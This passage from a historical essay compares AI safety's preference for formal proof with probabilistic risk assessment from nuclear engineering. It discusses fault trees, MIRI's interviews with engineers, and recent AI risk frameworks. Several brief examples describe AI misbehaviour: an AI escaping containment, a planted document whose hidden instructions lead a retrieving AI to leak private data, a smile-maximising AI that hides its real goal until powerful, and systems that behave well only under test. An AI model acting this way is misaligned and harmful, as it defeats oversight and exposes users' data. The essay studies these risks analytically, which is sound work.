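A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows what an analyst can learn without failure data. In it, catastrophe happens only if somebody builds a self-improving AI, containment fails and the AI's goals are unsafe. Containment fails if the builders install none or if the AI escapes. The goals are unsafe if the specification is wrong or if the code does not match it.

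| Cause | Best guess | Plausible range | Risk of catastrophe without this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds the AI | 50% | 10–90% | 0 |
| The builders install no containment | 30% | 10–60% | 3.4% |
| The AI escapes its containment | 20% | 2–80% | 5.0% |
| The specification is wrong | 30% | 5–80% | 1.1% |
| The code does not match the specification | 5% | 1–20% | 6.6% |

On the best guesses, containment fails with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the goals are unsafe with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335. The chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.335, or about 7.4 per cent.

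The estimate is extremely uncertain. The risk is about one in 1,400 if every guess is at the low end of its range and 70 per cent if every guess is at the high end. These extremes differ by a factor of about 1,000, but either one would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction.

The ranking of measures is more stable. Apart from not building the AI, getting the specification right reduces the risk most. If the other guesses stay the same, this holds as long as the chance of a wrong specification is above about 6 per cent. A perfect proof that the code matches the specification would lower the risk only from 7.4 to 6.6 per cent. Someone who thinks programming errors are much more common would get a different result, but others could see which estimate they had changed.

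Not building the AI removes the whole risk, but the fault tree does not show the drawbacks of that option. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, noted that a worldwide ban might be expensive to enforce and would sacrifice the benefits of AI. They suggested comparing how much risk each option removes for its cost, and thought safety research might be more cost-effective than a ban.

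### Guesses and missing branches

The obvious objection is that all these probabilities are guesses. Rasmussen's team could look up how often a diesel generator failed to start, even if the record came from another industry, but nobody has a record of how often theories of safe superintelligence are mistaken.

Barrett and Baum accepted that large parts of any such tree would have no data, and proposed using expert judgement more carefully. AI experts could decide which steps belong in the tree, while experienced technology forecasters estimated how long those steps usually take. Analysts could also test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who did well. These methods should remove some careless guesses, but success on questions with known answers is weak evidence of skill at predicting something unprecedented.

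They also warned that averaging estimates from experts who disagree about fundamentals can hide the disagreement. The combined figure of 25 per cent for Bostrom and Goertzel has this problem, although Baum and colleagues also reported the separate figures.

The tree may also leave out important paths. Analysts can add a box marked "other", but nobody knows what probability to put in it. Leaving out a path to catastrophe makes the total too low, while leaving out a safeguard makes it too high. The number of conditions can also affect the answer. Six conditions at 50 per cent each give a risk of 1.6 per cent, and at 90 per cent each they give 53 per cent. An analyst who adds more conditions and hesitates to call any of them nearly certain will therefore tend to get a low number.

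A defender of fault trees can reply that a proof also leaves out whatever its authors overlooked. The tree at least has a box for a mistaken choice of goals, so a critic can dispute the probability assigned to it or add another box beside it. Barrett and Baum argued that the discussion needed to build such an analysis is often its most useful result, even when the final numbers are unreliable.

This reply justifies drawing the fault tree but gives little support for the probability assigned to its top event. It also ignores that a proof can rule out a failure under its assumptions, whereas a fault tree only records someone's estimate of how likely the failure is.

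### Forecasts without parts

The community did not draw such trees itself, which may seem odd given how often its members used subjective probabilities. Yudkowsky was willing to accept 90 per cent confidence in an AI's invariant, and Fox and Sotala put probabilities on rival research strategies. Anna Salamon, who wrote with Yudkowsky about Gandhi's pill, presented a rough calculation of the value of research on AI risk in 2009. That year she also helped describe The Uncertain Future, a model for forecasting when advanced AI would arrive. Fallenstein, who worked on the Löbian obstacle, proposed a probability distribution for the arrival date in a 2013 MIRI paper.

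Most of these probabilities were about whole outcomes, such as when AI would arrive or whether a plan would succeed. Barrett and Baum described the danger as a race in which safety measures have to be ready before superintelligence arrives. They observed that several models already forecast when superintelligence would arrive, but models of when safety measures would be ready were less developed.

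A donor deciding whether AI risk deserves money may need only a forecast's rough chance of catastrophe, but an engineer deciding what to strengthen needs a PRA, which shows how that chance depends on each part. Two calculations can give nearly the same overall risk even when the probabilities of the parts differ. Baum and colleagues calculated a 25 per cent risk with their own weights and 26 per cent with equal weights, but the chance that the AI would fail to develop safe goals was about 90 per cent in the first calculation and 73 per cent in the second.

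MIRI's explanation was that nobody knew enough about the eventual AI. That is a weak reason not to draw Barrett and Baum's tree, because many of its boxes are about what people would do. Without knowing the AI's design, analysts could study whether builders would install containment or whether a review board would hear about a project. Fox and Sotala came close to this kind of analysis when they multiplied the chance of producing a safety measure by the chance that it would work.

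People still give a single probability for the whole catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) says that experts often give their best guess at the probability because there is little empirical evidence. Lohn does not think policymakers have to ask for probabilities, and recommends other ways of expressing uncertainty.

### Risk assessment for today's AI

Researchers have since adapted PRA to existing AI systems. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear method doesn't transfer directly. An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts, and developers can change its behaviour by retraining it. It may also fail in new ways that a fixed fault tree would not contain.

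They therefore ask assessors for bands of likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. To look for hazards, assessors take one feature of the AI at a time, such as its knowledge of biology or its access to the Internet, and ask what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be while everything else stayed the same. Then they trace the steps from the feature to the harm, and work backwards from possible harms.

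For example, an attacker might plant a document with hidden instructions in the files that an AI consults. The AI retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. This can happen without any component breaking. The method favours broad coverage over precision, and Wisakanto and colleagues grant that provable assurances about advanced AI would be the most dependable.

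European regulators now ask for something similar. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to its drafters' statement in *AI Act Documents* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A developer who follows it must estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk it has identified. The developer must then compare the estimates with measurable acceptance criteria chosen in advance, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

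This resembles the way nuclear regulators compare a calculated risk with a limit, but the code leaves much of the method open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and reports no consensus on what those methods are.

Developers' frameworks mostly set thresholds in words or by what a model can do. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template that draws mainly on the EU code. METR tells developers to consider the scale and probability of harm and to add a safety margin for uncertainty. But its example of an unacceptable level of cyber risk is a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks of a certain sophistication by itself, and it gives no maximum probability for such an attack.

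Some laws do set numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds cover only the severity of an event, whereas Farmer's line for reactors also specified how often people would tolerate it.

Researchers have produced actual estimates for narrower dangers, especially cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that combines how often attackers try, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. Experts estimate how much AI changes each quantity, and a computer simulation turns their answers into a range for expected yearly damage. The researchers have also tried replacing the human experts with language models, which is cheaper but means using AI to judge the danger from similar AI.

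These models have some of the Reactor Safety Study's weaknesses. Most assume that their inputs are independent, although an AI that is better at writing malicious code is probably also better at avoiding detection. Replacing that assumption takes a lot of work, because five inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. Many of the models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so workshop participants thought they were in effect lower bounds, which can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptably low.

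Analysts also cannot check the predictions against past catastrophes, because none of the kind they model has happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions and checking whether they rank the possible remedies in the same order, even if their estimates of total risk differ. Lewis and colleagues also favoured ranking, but they had some years of reactor operation against which to check the totals.

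## Whether the preference for proof kept the two traditions apart

Nuclear engineers were publishing fault trees by 1975, so the Singularity Institute could have drawn one for a self-improving AI long before Barrett and Baum did. An obvious explanation for why it didn't is that people who wanted proofs had little use for failure rates, so the two traditions developed separately. This explanation assumes that the traditions were separate, and that they would have been closer if the AI safety community had cared less about proof.

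### Evidence of a gap

Francis Rhys Ward's *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020) introduces two fields to each other. Ward had worked in both. He had been part of a programme on making autonomous systems safe, and was by then researching how AI can learn human values. He placed the first community within safety engineering. It sets safety requirements for a system and gathers evidence from tests, verification and expert knowledge that the system meets them. The second community worries about AI smarter than humans, and its classic work tackles problems in decision theory and game theory. Ward wanted the two to integrate, and mentioned a recent talk at Johns Hopkins that called for more collaboration. This is one person's impression, but he probably would not have written an introduction for each side if they already knew each other's work.

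Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), by contrast, concluded in *AI Safety for Everyone* that AI safety research is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. They searched two academic databases for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which ended in November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the total. Of the eight groups in their review, the largest dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and the smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included work on agents that modify their own code.

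But similar aims don't show contact between the two traditions. Someone who makes an image classifier robust to noise has much the same goal as a reliability engineer, but may never have read any reliability engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledged that they left out online forums such as LessWrong, as well as most preprints, so their database search would have missed the whole 2013 argument about layers of defence. Their review shows that many people outside the early AI safety community worked on safe AI, but it is weak evidence about the community itself.

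Reference lists are more direct evidence. Around 2012, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* called for a new field of "AI Safety Engineering". It was written by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, the LessWrong contributor who soon afterwards questioned the institute's plan. The paper cites nearly 90 works, including Hobbes's *Leviathan*, an Asimov robot story and the Unabomber's manifesto, but none about fault trees, hazard analysis, operator error, or reactor and aircraft accidents. The closest are a few papers by the computer scientist Diana Spears on assuring the behaviour of adaptive software agents, and the safety rules that biologists drew up for genetic engineering in the 1970s.

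Even so, some of Yampolskiy and Fox's proposals resemble an engineer's barriers. In one, a scientist has two possible cancer cures, each needing three years to develop, and asks a confined AI which to try first. People designed both cures, so neither can be a trick by the AI, and a wrong answer wastes only three years. The answer is also so short that the AI can hardly hide a message in it. Yampolskiy and Fox also wanted review boards to vet dangerous AI research. They based the confinement on computer security and the boards on medical ethics, and did not mention that nuclear engineers had long experience of containment and outside review.

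MIRI knew more of the engineering literature. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* cites research on verifying the US Air Force's flight-critical systems, and a paper by the computer scientist John Rushby on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to the essay, MIRI preferred not to build on the formal verification literature, partly because the mathematics of ideal agents was a much less crowded field. Formal verification was the branch of engineering closest to MIRI's own approach, so a preference for proof can't explain why MIRI passed it over.

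### The engineers MIRI talked to

In 2013 and 2014 MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, interviewed several researchers about high-assurance software. They included Kathleen Fisher, a programme manager at the American defence research agency DARPA; Gerwin Klein, who worked on the proof of seL4; and André Platzer, who studied how people can trust a computer that controls physical equipment.

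Muehlhauser saw people who worked on safety-critical systems as allies. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014), he described two "cultures" among AI scientists. Most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to wanted to build a working system first and make it safe near the end. Fisher and others in safety-critical work thought that strong guarantees usually require designers to plan for safety from the start. MIRI agreed with the second group, so its interest in proof brought it closer to some engineers.

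These contacts mostly shared MIRI's preference for proof, but they also discussed other parts of safety engineering. Vassev, who had developed software methods with NASA, described a four-step procedure. Engineers list a system's hazards, trace how each could lead from normal operation to an accident, work out what the system must be able to do to stay safe, and turn this into requirements. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to slow to 20 miles an hour near a school.

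Muehlhauser next asked how much formal methods add to confidence in a system, and suggested that they might raise a space probe's chance of success from 70 to 90 per cent. Vassev thought that formal methods and testing together could provide "up to 99%" assurance, though he called this an intuition. Both men accepted that no system can be 100 per cent safe.

Johann Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center told MIRI that any formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug, and that he would expect at least as many mistakes in a specification as in the code. When Muehlhauser asked whether formal methods could handle collision avoidance, Schumann described a mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany. Researchers had studied the aircraft's collision-warning system in detail and analysed it formally. But the pilots received conflicting messages from the system and understaffed air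 traffic control, and their airline had supposedly told them to ignore the system's warnings.

Schumann's other example was an engine explosion on a Qantas A380. The crew received about 400 diagnostic and error messages, some of which contradicted each other or would have been dangerous to act on. Luckily, they had time to sort through them. He thought that predicting how people behave when they share control with a machine was still a big unsolved problem.

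John Fox (not Joshua Fox), a medical AI specialist, brought up hazard analysis and regulation in MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety* (2014). For simple household and hospital robots, he recommended HAZOP, in which a team goes through a design part by part and asks what would happen if, say, a flow were too high, too low or reversed. He doubted that existing methods could guarantee the safety of an AGI, because it would meet hazards that its designers could not anticipate, and he thought such a guarantee might be impossible in principle.

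By 2014, MIRI had heard about hazard analysis, operators and understaffed organisations, but it did not add these topics to its research programme, which was still about ideal agents. The interviews show that MIRI was willing to listen and that it kept asking what a proof could add.

### Autopilots, Mars probes and a barrel

MIRI's leaders compared their aims with ordinary safety engineering in an October 2013 strategy discussion with three outsiders: Jacob Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser offered autopilot software as an imperfect analogy. Its designers need guarantees about how the system will behave, so they choose a different architecture from the one they would use if they only wanted to solve the problem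 cheaply.

Muehlhauser also mentioned robots sent to Mars, whose builders test some parts statistically, prove properties of others, and duplicate hardware in case a cosmic ray disrupts it. He thought a superintelligence would need the same mixture of methods and much more work, so he was not asking for proof alone. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because a robot on Mars would face so few unexpected situations.

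Amodei said that everyone present accepted that a general AI would be far more complicated than a Mars rover, but that they disagreed about how to respond. Yudkowsky wanted to try harder for formal guarantees, while Steinhardt thought in more statistical terms.

Yudkowsky answered that he trusted a statistical guarantee within its stated conditions. After 1,000 independent draws without a failure from a barrel whose contents never changed, he would put the next draw's chance of failure below one in 1,000. This is about right, since the formula applied earlier to a company's record of successful projects gives one in 1,002. But he did not think a superintelligence would be like another draw from the same barrel.

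Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose programmers have seen it make people happy 10,000 times. Its real goal is to produce smiles, and while it is weak, making people happy is the only way to get them. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything with smiley faces. Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional" AI, and Amodei thought its model of the world was strangely brittle. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between a smile and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI.

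The example shows why good test results may not carry over to new conditions, which is also a problem for tests of flight software. It is weaker support for proof, because a system proven to keep its goal would still have pursued smiles. The programmers lacked a way to see what the goal was, and Yudkowsky did say that opaque systems are more likely to fail in ways nobody expects.

Amodei and Steinhardt also doubted that an AI could be so capable and still have such badly chosen goals. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would make disabling mistakes about the world first, so safety might be linked to working at all. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said an AI could work without being safe. He argued that "reality doesn't bite back" when an AI's goals change, whereas a mistaken belief leads to failed predictions that the AI can notice.

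Yudkowsky's complaint was about evidence, as it had been in his argument with Fox and Sotala. He said he would gladly take a 99.999 per cent chance of success, but he didn't believe statistical testing could establish even a 90 per cent chance for a superintelligence.

### How the preference could divide people

An engineer who discovers that one blocked pipe could disable both relief valves on a pressure vessel has made progress, because the plant can fix the pipe. MIRI judged progress differently, by whether the work contributed to Friendly AI. In a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) published as a paraphrase, Muehlhauser told Steinhardt that people could work all day on problems very close to Friendly AI and contribute nothing of value to it. He said the most useful researchers kept asking how an AI would use their result, while those who treated the problem as an interesting logic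 puzzle or were writing for a mathematics journal tended to work on the wrong pieces.

This standard would have excluded most risk analysts, but it also excluded mathematicians who liked proof as much as Yudkowsky did. Steinhardt pointed out that researchers tend to work on what they can evaluate, and advised MIRI to find a good measure of progress on turning intuitive wishes into formal requirements. He thought specialists in program analysis would welcome such progress. They were fairly good at proving that a program meets its requirements, but found it much harder to write the right requirements. He didn't think decision theory had the same appeal, and didn't expect it to be relevant to AI safety.

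The lack of a working system also made cooperation harder, for reasons unrelated to the preference for proof. An analyst following Vassev's procedure would have got stuck on the second step, tracing how the system could go from normal operation to an accident, because nobody knew how the AI would work. Steinhardt suggested starting with existing systems and moving gradually to more complex ones. Muehlhauser agreed that easier problems could yield insights, but expected the hard problem to be different in kind, partly because people could not keep testing a self-improving AGI, switching it off and adjusting it.

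The preference mattered more when someone proposed a partial measure. A safety engineer who halves a failure rate has done something useful even if the risk remains high. Yudkowsky distrusted intermediate probabilities, as his reply to Fox and Sotala had shown. He told the October meeting that a team able to guarantee a 90 per cent chance of success could probably reach 99.99999 per cent with slightly more effort. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that simple constraints "have no value" against AIs smarter than humans, though they accepted confinement as a stopgap until such AIs exist.

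The Reactor Safety Study's narrow error bounds gave engineers reason to worry about false comfort too, but they responded by widening the bounds and adding barriers. People who expected any flaw to be fatal had less reason to learn those techniques. This seems the most direct way the standard behind the preference for proof could have kept them away from safety engineering.

### Other explanations

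The simplest rival explanation is that safety engineers had real systems to certify, while the AI safety community worried about a machine that did not exist. Muehlhauser complained that AI researchers would tell him AI was 300 years away without having studied the question. Steinhardt defended them because he thought long-range predictions had a terrible record, and that a researcher could sensibly work on the next problem whether AI was 30 or 100 years away.

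This probably explains much of why engineers stayed away from MIRI. It explains less well why MIRI made so little use of the engineers' methods, since Barrett and Baum later applied fault trees to the same hypothetical machine.

Publication habits also made the work hard to find. An engineer who searched a journal database would not see a LessWrong discussion. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* notes that work on what an AGI should be like had no established publication venues, supervisors or peers. Yampolskiy and Fox asked their readers to start journals and conferences. Steinhardt thought cultural distance and poor communication were perhaps a bigger problem for MIRI than the number of unfamiliar arguments a newcomer had to follow. He found much of Yudkowsky's writing unclear and better at winning converts than at informing sceptics. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky had a different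 standard of clarity and wanted readers to feel an idea "in their bones".

The choice of audience was partly deliberate. Yudkowsky told the October meeting that MIRI was gathering people to do the research, more than people who would influence others. He had never had much hope of showing safety results to some AI project 30 years later. That plan gave him little reason to write for safety engineers. He chose it because he thought designers had to build in safety from the ground up, a view many safety engineers shared.

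The documents contain less evidence about funding. Donations largely funded MIRI, so it could pursue questions that no regulator or customer had asked. Its outside reviewers in 2016 were mostly computer science professors, and it did not have to satisfy a nuclear or aviation regulator, which safety engineers usually must. These differences made it easier for the two groups to ignore each other, but they don't explain why the groups would want to.

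Machine learning's distance from safety engineering better explains why the two traditions stayed apart. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) observes that many of AI's most useful methods are among the hardest for people to inspect. It quotes Kurd (2005), who wrote that the difficulty of interpreting neural networks hinders their use in safety-critical settings. The aviation standard demands that developers trace pieces of code to requirements, but a trained network has no separate pieces of code to trace.

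Many people in AI also had little interest in safety, and few of them were insisting on a mathematical proof. John Fox had assumed that AI researchers would accept a "duty of care" like that of drug companies, but by 2014 he called this naive. As far as he could tell, most AI professionals regarded safety as irrelevant to interesting scientific questions or as science fiction, and commercial suppliers considered it less important than getting and keeping customers.

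A rough comparison helps to separate the explanations:

| Group | Strong preference for proof | Working system to study | Used risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation's verification engineers | Often | Yes | Yes, alongside proof |
| MIRI, 2013–2014 | Yes | No | Little |
| Most machine-learning researchers, 2013–2014 | No | Yes | Little |
| Barrett and Baum, 2016 | No | No | Yes |

Aviation engineers combined proof with risk analysis, so a preference for proof does not by itself stop people from using risk analysis. Machine-learning researchers had no such preference, yet they made little use of risk analysis. Four groups are too few to show whether the preference kept the two traditions apart, and the groups differed in other ways. Aviation regulators, for example, demanded several kinds of evidence about the same aircraft, which forced specialists to fit their work together. Neither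 MIRI nor most machine-learning researchers faced such a demand.

### After the turn to experiments

If the preference for proof had been the only cause, the gap between the two traditions should have closed once most AI safety researchers stopped looking for theorems. According to Burden, the field became increasingly empirical after 2014, as deep learning showed what advanced AI might look like. Amodei and Steinhardt, the sceptics of 2013, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of problems that researchers could study in existing machine-learning systems.

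Four years later, Ward still described two communities. He knew about the change, since he called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* "seminal" and noted that newer work studied current AI techniques. Most of the field's new members did not share the preference for proof, but the gap remained, so something else must have been helping to maintain it.

The preference for proof may have helped to create the gap, which other things then preserved. The dates don't rule this out. By 2020 each community had its own vocabulary, research centres and reading lists, and a newcomer to AI safety who never thought about Löb's theorem would still learn the field from people who had not studied hazard analysis. The two communities also still had different goals. The newer AI safety researchers experimented on existing systems partly to learn about future ones, while the safety engineers wanted to know whether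 a particular system was fit to use.

The gap has narrowed since then, as recent attempts to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI show. Some researchers were still pursuing proofs when that work began, which suggests that the two approaches can coexist.

### Complaints since 2025

Recent critics mostly blame the separation on something other than the preference for proof. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that a narrow focus on human extinction "sidelines the work of safety and system engineers" who are already repairing today's brittle systems. She based her case partly on a review of 383 papers, of which only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. The review probably understates interest in extinction because it left out the forums where people discuss it most.

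Kasirzadeh wanted AI developers to build in redundancy, monitor systems continuously, and revise their rules as evidence accumulates, as aviation, nuclear power and medicine all do. She proposed a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, and expert bodies that would audit AI models and publish warnings.

Practising safety engineers can make a more specific complaint. Before a hazardous plant opens, its operator may have to present a safety case, let independent experts challenge it, and name someone with the authority to stop operations. A company that only tested its own reactor and published a policy on responsible use would not meet this standard. The complaint doesn't depend on failure rates for superintelligence, so the lack of data is a poor reason to ignore it. But some engineers wrongly assume that their methods will work on advanced AI unchanged. A safety case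 can also create false confidence if its evidence comes from a system that behaves well only during tests.

One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answered is that remedies for present-day AI will not scale to superintelligence. She replied that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps. Early aircraft inspections, for example, developed over decades into today's strict rules. This is a good answer if AI's failures remain small enough to learn from, but it does not address Yudkowsky's first-try argument, which concerns a failure that nobody could learn from.

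The other objection is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money to important problems. She accepted that this focus has some value, but thought it does harm when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. She suggested that visible short-term improvements could make long-term research easier to justify. This is plausible, though she offered no data on whether funding one kind of work reduces funding for the other.

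Her near-miss database could help both sides, even if they disagree about extinction. In aviation, engineers use records of errors that did not end in a crash to find weaknesses before they cause one. For AI, the records could also show whether people are catching errors in each new generation of systems sooner or later than in the last, which would be evidence for or against the premises of the first-try argument.
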